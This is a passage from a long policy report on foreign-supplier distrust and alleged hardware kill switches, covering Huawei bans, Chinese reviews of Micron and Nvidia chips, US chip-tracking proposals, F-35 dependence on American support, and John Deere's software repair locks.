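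The usual answer is that Huawei's record matters less than who can give it orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei obtained legal opinions that the law doesn't oblige it to plant backdoors, but a company in China would struggle to refuse the security services whatever its lawyers think. Malcolm Turnbull, who was Australia's prime minister when the country prepared its ban, argued that capability takes years to build while intent can change quickly. A clean record also can't rule out future sabotage, because a government planning to disable a rival's network in a war would leave it alone until then.

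Germany's legal tests follow this reasoning. The interior ministry asked three questions that do not involve testing the equipment: whether a foreign government controls the manufacturer, whether the manufacturer has taken part in activities harmful to German or allied security, and whether using its components fits German, EU and NATO security policy.

The argument from legal power is strong, but a supplier cannot answer it through its conduct or through inspections, and it applies to every country that can give its companies orders. A Chinese buyer could make the same argument against American equipment and cite the histories of Crypto AG and ZTE. In practice, governments apply it to suppliers from states they regard as likely adversaries, so its use depends on a political judgement about the state.

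Huawei and Beijing also call the bans protectionism. China told the World Trade Organization in June 2026 that the EU draft was discriminatory, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Trump's willingness to bargain over ZTE in trade talks lends the charge some support. But the United States has no large maker of base stations to protect, and the main beneficiaries were Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. The charge is more plausible against the EU, though European operators are among the draft's loudest opponents.

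### Who kept buying, and at what cost

Huawei remained the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, with about 30 percent of the market, much of it in China. Many operators in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia kept buying from it. Brazil let it supply commercial 5G networks but required a separate network for the government. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026) reports that Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, and describes Spain and Germany as the EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers.

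Estimates of the cost of replacement vary widely by source. In 2019 the GSMA, an industry association, estimated that a ban would cost Europe an extra €55 billion. Strand Consult estimated that replacing Chinese equipment there would cost $3.5 billion, partly because operators would soon have replaced much of it anyway. The German government told parliament that it had no figures on what replacement would cost operators.

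Removal has been slow even where the law requires it. The British operator BT missed the end-of-2023 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core network, although only some older services still used the equipment. Britain's final deadline is one year away, and Germany's second deadline is three years away.

In most of these cases the companies paying for the equipment wanted to keep it. The heads of 17 European operators warned in 2026 that forced removal could drain the money for building 5G and 6G, according to the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (*Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*, 2026). Seyfferth's *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act* (2026) reports that Deutsche Telekom urged the German government to resist the EU law. An operator saves money by buying cheaper equipment, but it would bear only a small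 part of the damage if a hostile state shut down the network, because hospitals, railways and everybody else would suffer too. It can therefore be rational for operators to accept a risk that their governments reject.

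## Chinese security reviews of Micron and Nvidia chips

China has excluded American chips on grounds much like those Western governments gave for excluding Huawei. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened a review of the products that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, sold in China. The CAC cited the National Security Law of 2015, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and review rules revised in 2021, according to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023).

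Seven weeks later the CAC announced that it had found "relatively serious" cybersecurity risks, in the translation Bloomberg (2023) used. Operators of critical information infrastructure had to stop buying from Micron. China defines such infrastructure broadly, and Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases* suggested that it could include telecoms, transport and finance. Other customers, such as phone makers, could keep buying. The CAC gave no details of the risks, as JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) points out, so nobody outside the agency can check the finding.

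Memory chips have no network connection, so they are an unlikely starting point for spying, but Micron also sells storage drives, which run their own internal software (firmware). In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described spying tools, widely attributed to the NSA, that could rewrite the firmware of drives from more than a dozen manufacturers, including Micron. The worry about Micron therefore wasn't absurd, but Samsung was on the same list and China took no action against it.

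The timing also suggests retaliation. The United States had sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips the previous October, and the CAC announced its finding on the last day of a G7 summit at which rich democracies discussed reducing their dependence on China. Global Times' *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* cited experts who called the ban an individual case that didn't target any country. Micron was a convenient target because Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, made similar memory chips, so Chinese buyers could buy from them instead.

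China provided about 11 percent of Micron's revenue in the financial year before the ban, according to TechNode's *China bars US chipmaker Micron from key infrastructure projects* (2023). In June 2023 Micron estimated that about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk. The damage was greatest in data centres. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered, but that it would keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers.

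### The H20 summons

Nvidia's chips are much harder to replace. The company designs the processors (GPUs) that most AI developers use to train and run their models. To comply with American export controls, Nvidia made the H20, a slower version of its H100 chip, for China. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 but let them resume in mid-July.

On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20 and hand over documents. In its statement, translated in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), the CAC said that American lawmakers had demanded tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The CAC didn't name the experts, and heise online knew of no confirmation that the technology existed.

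The CAC's action on Nvidia was weaker than its Micron review, since it requested an explanation and didn't announce a ban. Officials then privately discouraged purchases. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), they sent notices to a range of companies over several weeks and warned most strongly against using the H20 for government or national security work.

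### The American proposals behind the suspicion

American politicians had discussed both tracking and disabling chips. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters he was planning a bill that would require regulators to track chips after sale and would stop chips from booting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

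The bill that Foster and seven colleagues introduced in the House of Representatives that month, the Chip Security Act, contained only the tracking part. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. The bill would require a location check on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would later study further mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and to verify what a chip is used to compute, and could then require them. A Chinese official could reasonably expect the controls to grow. On 23 July, eight days before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

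The CAC's claim about "mature" shutdown technology may distort statements like those in a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report proposed licensing controls on AI chips and said that much of the necessary functionality was already in widespread use. It was describing what chipmakers could build and did not claim that Nvidia had built such controls.

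The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected even to the tracking mandates, calling them "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which would revive the part of the 2025 plan that most resembles a kill switch.

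The Chip Security Act may be close to passing. In November it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. These are presumably the same three.

### Locating a chip and disabling it

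The Chip Security Act would allow several kinds of location check, including inspections and statements from the company. The strictest uses signals. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time t, the chip can be no further away than

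d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away and would need at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key or leaving the chip near the server. A slow reply proves little, since the network may just be busy.

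This procedure does not stop the chip from working. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, the server gets no reply and the chip keeps running. To be able to disable it, the designer would have to add a remote disable function or a licence that the chip must keep renewing.

Location checks and licence checks are still related, because both would use a secret key that identifies the chip. The H100 already has such a key, which Nvidia included so that customers can check that the chip is genuine. A chipmaker that has built a location check has done part of the work for a licence check, and a government that finds a chip in the wrong country has an obvious reason to want it switched off.

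### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia told reporters on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. On 5 August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber denied that Nvidia had put kill switches in its chips and argued that nobody should, so he was addressing Washington as much as Beijing.

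Reber's main argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a good argument, because anyone who stole the means of operating the switch could disable hospital scanners and data centres around the world, and suppliers do lose secrets. In 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and leaked two of the certificates it used to sign software, which criminals then used to disguise malware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to compulsory location checks, where it is weaker because a thief who could only locate chips would do far less harm than one who could disable them. Nvidia also already has a central point of control of a sort, since its recent GPUs run only firmware that it has signed.

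The chips could also contain a kill switch even if adding one would be a bad idea. Companies shipped the Dual EC random number generator for years, although it was a bad idea too.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping copies of the keys so that it could listen in. Nvidia's post cites flaws that security researchers found in the chip. The best-known one, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, so it doesn't show that a backdoor lets criminals in. The chip is better evidence for Reber's other point, that disclosed government access destroys customers' confidence, because hardly anyone outside the government bought phones containing it. Nvidia therefore has a strong commercial reason to avoid a switch that customers know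 about, but a weaker one to avoid a switch it expects them never to find.

Reber also rejects the comparison with "find my phone" features, because these are optional software under the user's control. The distinction is a real one, and it is what separates Apple's Activation Lock from Deye's inverters. But Nvidia hasn't always kept to it. In 2021 it sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed, because Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers. It had announced the limit in advance, and the limit needed no remote command. It shows that Nvidia can build a product that recognises a use and restricts it against the owner's wishes. (Nvidia then accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit, which rather supports Reber's point about relying on such controls.)

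In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional monitoring tool for data centre operators, later known as Fleet Intelligence, which reports the condition and approximate location of their GPUs. Nvidia said the software could only read data from the chips, not change their settings, and repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, for companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs, known as "neoclouds". Its records help customers prove to the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. Nvidia had opposed tighter controls in the past (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The software still only reports, and it covers just over 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia can no longer say that all its location tools depend on the user's consent.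 A cloud company that refuses presumably risks losing its supply of chips.

### What Chinese companies bought

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the American ban took hold. It sold about $50 million worth in the quarter from late July to late October, after Washington had lifted the ban and the CAC had summoned the company. Demand fell somewhat less than sales did, because Chinese companies had been stockpiling in case of a ban. Large orders never came, which Nvidia blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

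Beijing then widened its restrictions. In September 2025 the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product designed for China, according to the Financial Times. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

In December 2025, meanwhile, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. Two months later, a US export official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that another official said in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity"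 had arrived.

By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In August China let in the first deliveries, deciding on each import licence separately. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

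AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion even at $20,000 each, and the real price is probably higher. Some chips may have reached Hong Kong before Nvidia counted them as sold, or the estimate of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high.

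Nvidia didn't explain why it had stopped selling AI chips to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was changing the company's market. So the absence of sales since then isn't evidence of Chinese resistance, because Nvidia has withdrawn too.

Chinese companies showed little sign of fearing a kill switch. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Companies that expected Nvidia to disable its hardware would hardly spend this much on it. They wanted to buy despite their government's objections,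 as Europe's mobile operators did with Huawei.

### Evidence for a switch in the H20

There is no public evidence that the H20 contains a kill switch. The CAC has published no test results and no description of how a switch would work. Nobody has reported an H20 that stopped on command, even though Chinese companies had installed a great many of them before the summons.

Outsiders can't rule out a secret switch either. The H100, on which the H20 is based, has 80 billion transistors, too many for a customer to inspect. The chip's firmware is closed, and customers can't replace it. A customer can watch the network traffic in a data centre and block outside connections, which would stop an ordinary remote command but not a hidden timer. But installing a switch would be a big commercial risk for Nvidia, since a single proven case would give every foreign customer a reason to leave. A secret switch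 is therefore unlikely, but a customer has to take this partly on trust.

### Why China objected

*For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) notes that the summons came just days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm. In September, during another round of talks in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law. The timing of both suggests that Beijing was using Nvidia as leverage in the talks. If Beijing had been bargaining for better chips, it would presumably have accepted the H200s when they were offered, but it kept most of them out. It may have been holding out for the newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still would not let Nvidia sell to China, or for something unrelated to chips.

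Support for domestic chipmakers fits China's later actions better. The Financial Times reported that regulators ordered the halt to RTX Pro 6000D purchases after concluding that Chinese processors were as good as the Nvidia chips sold in China. According to The Information, officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference (running finished models). Chinese chips lag furthest behind in training, so this policy lets companies import what they can't get at home and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

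A planner worried about an American cut-off might choose the same rule, because losing training chips would delay the next model, while losing inference chips would take down services already in use. The 2025 warnings concentrated on government work, which also looks like a real security policy. A hidden switch was not the only risk, since Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, showing how easily it could stop supply. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had then said that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that this insulted Chinese leaders and encouraged regulators to act against the H20.

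Lutnick was describing supply dependence. China would object to that dependence even if Nvidia could prove that its chips had no kill switch. Buying Chinese chips reduces the dependence and also helps the companies that make them, so it is difficult to separate Beijing's security motives from its industrial policy. The RTX Pro 5500 is the best test of these motives so far. If China admits millions of these cards while rationing the H200, fear of a remote shutdown can't be the main reason for the rationing, since Nvidia supplies both products and controls their firmware.

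## Fighter aircraft and the alleged F-35 kill switch

China and the United States are rivals, so it isn't surprising that China distrusts American chips. But in March 2025 some American allies began to voice similar worries about the F-35, a Lockheed Martin stealth fighter that 20 countries had signed up for. The United States had just suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, after President Trump quarrelled with Zelensky at the White House. It resumed both within about a week, but by then newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain were asking whether the Pentagon could switch off an ally's fighters too.

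The most specific claim came from Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German electronics company Hensoldt. He told the tabloid Bild that the kill switch was "more than just a rumour", but that it would be much easier to ground the aircraft by withholding the mission planning system. He gave no evidence for a switch, and Hensoldt makes radars for a European rival, the Eurofighter. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German ambassador to Washington, made a more careful argument that didn't depend on a switch. He said Germany could consider cancelling its order if it had to fear that the United States would treat German F-35s as it was treating Ukraine.

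On 5 March, Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said of the alleged kill switch that he had "no indication that this is possible". Two days later, the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft from outside, for example by interfering with its electronics. Lockheed Martin referred journalists to both statements, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. On 18 March, the Pentagon's F-35 programme office said, "There is no kill switch," according to an article on Lockheed Martin's website.

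The Belgian and Swiss statements are weaker evidence than they look, because neither country can read the aircraft's source code. The Pentagon said in 2009 that it would share the code with none of its partners. A switch is still unlikely, because nobody has produced evidence of one and the Pentagon has little need for it. The US military also flies far more F-35s than anyone else, so a hidden way to disable them would be a valuable target for Chinese or Russian hackers.

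### Grounding an F-35 without a switch

Buyers have more reason to worry about depending on the United States for supplies than about a kill switch. The programme office promised every customer "full functionality and support", but a future president could break that promise. Three days after the office denied the kill switch claim, Trump presented a new American fighter, the F-47, and said he would like to sell allies a version toned down by about 10 percent because "someday, maybe they're not our allies".

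An air force that lost American support would probably notice the effects first in its mission planning. Almost every F-35 relies on a logistics network called ALIS, which a newer system, ODIN, is gradually replacing. Ground crews use the network to order parts and track maintenance, and it carries pilots' mission plans to the aircraft. Crews could keep maintenance records by hand for a while, but plans for flying past enemy air defences would get worse within days. Customers worried about this network long before 2025. For years, foreign air forces could not stop it from sending secret data to the United States, and Insinna (2019) reports in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* that the programme's problems led two countries to threaten to leave.

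Mission data files would go out of date next. Each file is a library of the radars and other transmitters that an F-35 may meet. The aircraft's computers compare incoming signals with the library to identify threats, and use it to find the route where enemy radar is least likely to detect the aircraft. American facilities program the files for most foreign customers, who pay for the work but may not run independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, and TWZ quotes the defence analyst Bill Sweetman as saying that the United States definitively refused in 2009.

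A file already on the aircraft would keep working, but it would become less accurate as the enemy changed its radars. That might take months or years in peacetime but only weeks in a war. Something like this may have happened to Ukraine in March 2025, when Forbes reported that the United States had stopped helping it update the radar jammers on its F-16s, which are older American fighters.

Spare parts would run out over weeks or months, depending on how many the country had in stock. F-35 users share a global pool of parts, and many of the aircraft's electronics come in sealed boxes, so customers have to send them to designated facilities for repair. Even the US military struggles to get enough parts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that in March 2023 American F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions only about 55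 percent of the time.

Losing software updates would do the least immediate harm. The aircraft would still fly with its old software, but it wouldn't get new weapons or fixes for faults. Britain is already waiting to use its Meteor air-to-air missile on the F-35, and doesn't expect to be able to until the early 2030s. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. He didn't explain how, and a jailbreak wouldn't supply spare parts.

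American export permission matters most before delivery and when an owner wants to transfer the aircraft. The Swiss defence department says that the country needs nobody's consent to defend itself with its weapons, and that the American rules only stop it from transferring them to third countries. That is probably right about the law, but permission to use an aircraft is of little help without the parts to keep it flying.

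These timings are estimates, because the United States has never cut off a country that was already flying the F-35. The best comparison is Iran, which received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution. The United States then stopped all support. Iran still used the aircraft throughout its eight-year war with Iraq, partly by stripping some for parts and smuggling in more parts, and kept a few flying for decades. The F-35 would probably fare worse, since it depends much more on software and data, and its stealth coating needs specialised facilities. But even a complete cut-off wouldn't ground a well-stocked fleet immediately.

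### Israel and Turkey

Israel saw the problem early and negotiated a way around much of it. It can operate its F-35s outside the American logistics network, install its own software and carry out the most demanding maintenance itself. TWZ says that no other country has such a deal. Israel still has to get spare parts from abroad and pays for its F-35s largely with American military aid, so Washington could do a great deal of damage by refusing support, and the deal mainly gives Israel more time before that damage sets in.

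Turkey was a partner in the F-35 programme, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles, and kept F-35s that Turkey had paid for but not yet flown home. The United States also found other manufacturers for the Turkish parts.

Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 program weakens the argument, often made to reassure Europeans, that the dependence is mutual. Greg Bagwell, a former senior Royal Air Force officer, pointed out in March 2025 that the British arms company BAE Systems, which makes part of every F-35, got 42 percent of its revenue from the United States. But making F-35 parts did not protect Turkey from expulsion. Still, the expulsion followed a long public dispute over a particular purchase, so it isn't evidence that Washington would cut off an ally without warning.

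### Customers with signed contracts

Denmark had the best reason to fear American control, because Trump was demanding that it give up Greenland. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee and had helped choose the F-35, said in March 2025 that he regretted that choice. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if Denmark refused. In October 2025 the Danish government announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s, in addition to the 27 it had already ordered.

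Denmark was not necessarily being inconsistent. It already had pilots, mechanics and hangars for the F-35, and a second type of fighter would have needed its own. Sixteen more aircraft also add less to its dependence on the United States than the first 27 did, since a country that has retired its other fighters is already in serious trouble if Washington cuts it off.

Switzerland's order changed because of a dispute over money. The government had told voters that it would buy 36 aircraft at a fixed price of about 6 billion francs. In 2025 the United States said there was no fixed price, and the Swiss Department of Defence estimated that the aircraft could cost an extra 650 million to 1.3 billion francs. Trump imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods that August, but the government did not cancel the order.

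In March 2026 the Swiss government cut its order from 36 F-35s to about 30. Buying all 36 would have cost another 1.1 billion francs, and the government asked for only 394 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Swiss cutting F-35 order by six, facing up to five year Patriot* (2026). For security reasons, it refused to withdraw from the contract. It had earlier warned that it could not guarantee the safety of Swiss airspace from 2032, when its old fighters wear out. Parliament approved the money in September. A proposal to pay for all 36 failed by 102 votes to 89, according to La Télé's *Le Parlement approuve 394 millions supplémentaires pour les F-35* (2026).

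A Swiss parliamentary committee found that the two sides had never agreed on a fixed price, according to Larson (2026) in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*. The government may simply have misread its contract, even though the price increase looks a lot like hold-up because it came once Switzerland had no good way out.

The Swiss public was much more hostile than the government. Defence Industry Europe's *Poll shows majority of Swiss oppose purchase of F-35A Lightning II fighter* describes surveys in March and April 2025 in which about 81 percent of respondents viewed the purchase negatively. Some of them surely had the kill switch in mind, but they had other reasons to dislike the deal, including its cost and Trump.

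Germany ordered 35 F-35s in 2022 mainly because of nuclear sharing, a NATO arrangement under which some allies' aircraft would carry American nuclear bombs in a war. The German Tornados that have this job are near the end of their service lives. The F-35A, the version Germany ordered, is already certified to carry the newest bomb, and the Eurofighter isn't. A labour representative at Airbus, which helps build the Eurofighter, called for Germany to cancel the F-35s in March 2025, but the government kept the order. German and foreign media later reported that it was considering buying more.

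A kill switch would add very little to American control over the nuclear mission, because the United States keeps the bombs in its own custody until just before their use. Germany couldn't carry out that mission against Washington's wishes, whatever aircraft it flew. Neither could Belgium, which has the same nuclear role and decided in 2025 to buy 11 more F-35s. Britain announced that June that it would buy 12 F-35As to join the nuclear mission.

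In June 2026, *What is a sixth-generation fighter jet?* (Granda, 2026) described Lockheed Martin as selling F-35s "in droves". But deliveries are a poor measure of buyers' confidence, since air forces order fighters years ahead. The new orders from Denmark, Belgium and Britain are better evidence, because all three governments placed them after the kill-switch story had spread.

### Countries still free to choose

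Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, said in March 2025 that the United States might "bring limitations in use, maintenance, components". He accurately described how buyers depend on the United States, and he didn't need to claim that a kill switch existed. But Portugal had no F-35 order to cancel, so he risked little by saying this.

Spain went further and dropped its interest in the F-35 in August 2025, saying it would rely on the Eurofighter and, later, on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter that France, Germany and Spain planned to develop together. Spain had set aside €6.25 billion for new fighters in its 2023 budget and was reportedly considering up to 50 F-35s. According to SpaceWar, the newspaper El País, which broke the story, attributed the decision to a plan to spend in Europe most of an additional €10.5 billion for defence. Spain helps build the Eurofighter, so choosing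 it also supported Spanish jobs. The defence ministry's public explanation did not mention a kill switch.

Spain's choice ruled out the F-35B, the only new Western fighter that could replace its navy's ageing Harriers, which can land vertically on its one aircraft-carrying ship. In July 2025, a few weeks before Spain announced its choice, its most senior officer said the country had no alternative with comparable stealth or ability to combine sensor data, according to Army Recognition's *Spain ends talks with US for F-35 fighter jets and renews interest*.

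France and Germany then abandoned the joint FCAS fighter, the European half of the plan, in June 2026 because Dassault and Airbus couldn't agree on how to build it. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, called this "very worrying for Europe", according to SpaceWar's *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*. Spain has not publicly returned to the F-35, and its air force plans to buy another batch of combat aircraft in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Spanish Air Force Vision Outlines Procurement Plans*. Staying away from the F-35 after losing the expected replacement is stronger evidence of resistance than the original decision, though it is still hard to say how much of that resistance is to American control.

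### Canada's long review

Canada signed an agreement for 88 F-35s in January 2023. In March 2025, as Trump imposed tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st state, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of the purchase. Bill Blair, then defence minister, said he would talk to rival manufacturers, especially about assembling and maintaining fighters in Canada. Local maintenance would create jobs and also make a foreign cut-off less damaging, so the two motives are hard to separate.

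By late October 2026 the review was still open. Canada had committed money for only 16 aircraft, ordered spare parts, and just received its first two jets at a base in Arizona. According to The Canadian Press' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026), the current minister, David McGuinty, set no deadline and said the government would take all the time it needed to weigh factors such as industrial benefits and new autonomous aircraft.

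The Swedish company Saab wants Canada to buy its Gripen E instead of some of the F-35s. According to *Sorry, F-35* (Buckby, 2026), Saab has proposed a minimum order of 40 aircraft and an assembly line in Canada, and its estimate of the jobs this would create has reached 10,000. Canada's auditor general found in June 2025 that the estimated cost of the 88 F-35s had risen from C$19 billion to C$27.7 billion. A government might well reconsider a purchase for these economic reasons alone.

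American officials have applied pressure as well. In January 2026 the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, said that if Canada didn't buy the F-35s, the two countries would have to change NORAD, their joint air defence command, and American fighters might fly in Canadian airspace more often. This may have persuaded some Canadians to support keeping the order, but it also supports the critics' claim that the aircraft comes with political conditions. The Starshield speed limits that October gave the critics another example. Kauffmann (2026) argued in *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* that Canada could end up in Ukraine's position.

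The comparison is imperfect because Canada's fighters help defend the United States, so disabling them would open a gap in American defences. Washington would have a strong reason to do so only in a serious conflict with Canada, and a few dozen Gripens would not protect Canada very well then either.

### What a rival aircraft would change

Buying the Gripen E would give Canada more independence than buying the F-35, since Saab offers its customers more control over software and mission data. But Canada would still depend on the United States, because the Gripen E's engine comes from General Electric. Saab therefore needs American permission to export the aircraft, and the engine needs American parts.

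The Eurofighter has a European engine and the French Rafale a French one, so both are much less exposed, but both still use some American technology. Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently* reproduces the Swiss defence department's argument that all Western fighters, including European ones, use the American Link-16 data link and GPS navigation. The department added that the F-35 can also fight without them. In 2018 the United States held up the sale of French Scalp missiles for Egypt's Rafales because the missiles contained an American component.

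Choosing a rival also means accepting a less capable aircraft, at least by these buyers' own measures. Switzerland's 2021 evaluation ranked the F-35 above the Eurofighter, the Rafale and Boeing's Super Hornet, and found it the cheapest over 30 years, although the later price dispute casts doubt on the cost finding. In Canada's 2021 evaluation, which Radio-Canada obtained, the F-35 scored 95 percent for military capability and the Gripen 33 percent. These scores depend on what the buyer asked for, and a country that mainly needs to patrol its own airspace gets less from stealth than one that plans to attack defended targets.

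Replacing the F-35 would remove only part of a buyer's dependence on the United States. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, argued in March 2025 that the aircraft's data files aren't the main problem for a country that relies on the United States for its targeting, satellite communications, surveillance and munitions. He estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

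### Complaints and orders

None of these governments has publicly abandoned a signed F-35 contract over American control. Portugal and Spain had not ordered the aircraft, so they could object or walk away much more easily. Canada has put off a decision but kept taking delivery. Denmark, whose politicians made some of the most alarming statements, ordered more. The strength of a country's objections was therefore a poor guide to what its government bought, and the alternatives available to that government were a better guide.

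Air defence missiles suggest the same thing, because Europe makes a usable alternative. In September 2025 Denmark chose the French-Italian SAMP/T system over the American Patriot. Switzerland began considering a European system after the United States delayed its Patriot deliveries by four to five years to give Ukraine priority. Price and delivery times can explain both decisions without any fear of a kill switch. But in the Swiss case Washington had decided who would go without, and the Swiss government responded by looking for a second supplier. It could add a second missile system without giving up the Patriots, whereas adding a second type of fighter would have been much more expensive.

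## Software locks on farm equipment and the right to repair

Farmers who own John Deere tractors have run into software locks for years, whereas what F-35 buyers fear may never happen. A software lock is code that blocks a repair, part or function until the manufacturer authorises it. For a long time Deere & Company, the largest maker of farm equipment in the United States, gave only its authorised dealers the tool that could open all its locks. American farmers sued over this, lobbied for new laws and sometimes used pirated software, but most of them kept buying from Deere.

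### How the lock works

A large tractor or combine harvester can have more than 20 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that monitor and control functions such as fuel injection. When a sensor reading looks wrong, an ECU records a fault code. A mechanic then needs software that can communicate with the ECUs to read the code, run tests and clear the code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, gives the most detailed public description of Deere's system in its *Amended Complaint* (2025) against the company. The two sides settled before a trial could test that description.

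Replacing an ECU or certain sensors and valves involves an extra step called parts pairing. The mechanic connects Deere's diagnostic program, Service ADVISOR, to the tractor, downloads a file for that machine from Deere's server and installs it. A farmer who had the right part and knew how to fit it still couldn't complete the repair without the program. In 2017 Deere began selling farmers a weaker version that couldn't install these files. It later cost $3,160 for the first year. One Deere employee expected the price to put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

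Emissions faults cause some of the worst trouble at harvest. Many modern diesel engines inject a urea solution into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. If this system seems to have failed, the software cuts the engine's power, eventually leaving the machine in what farmers call "limp mode". This can happen when only a sensor is broken. The farmer may be able to replace the sensor but still need the dealer's tool to restore full power. The software cuts the power without a command from Deere, but the farmer needs someone authorised by Deere to get the tractor working again.

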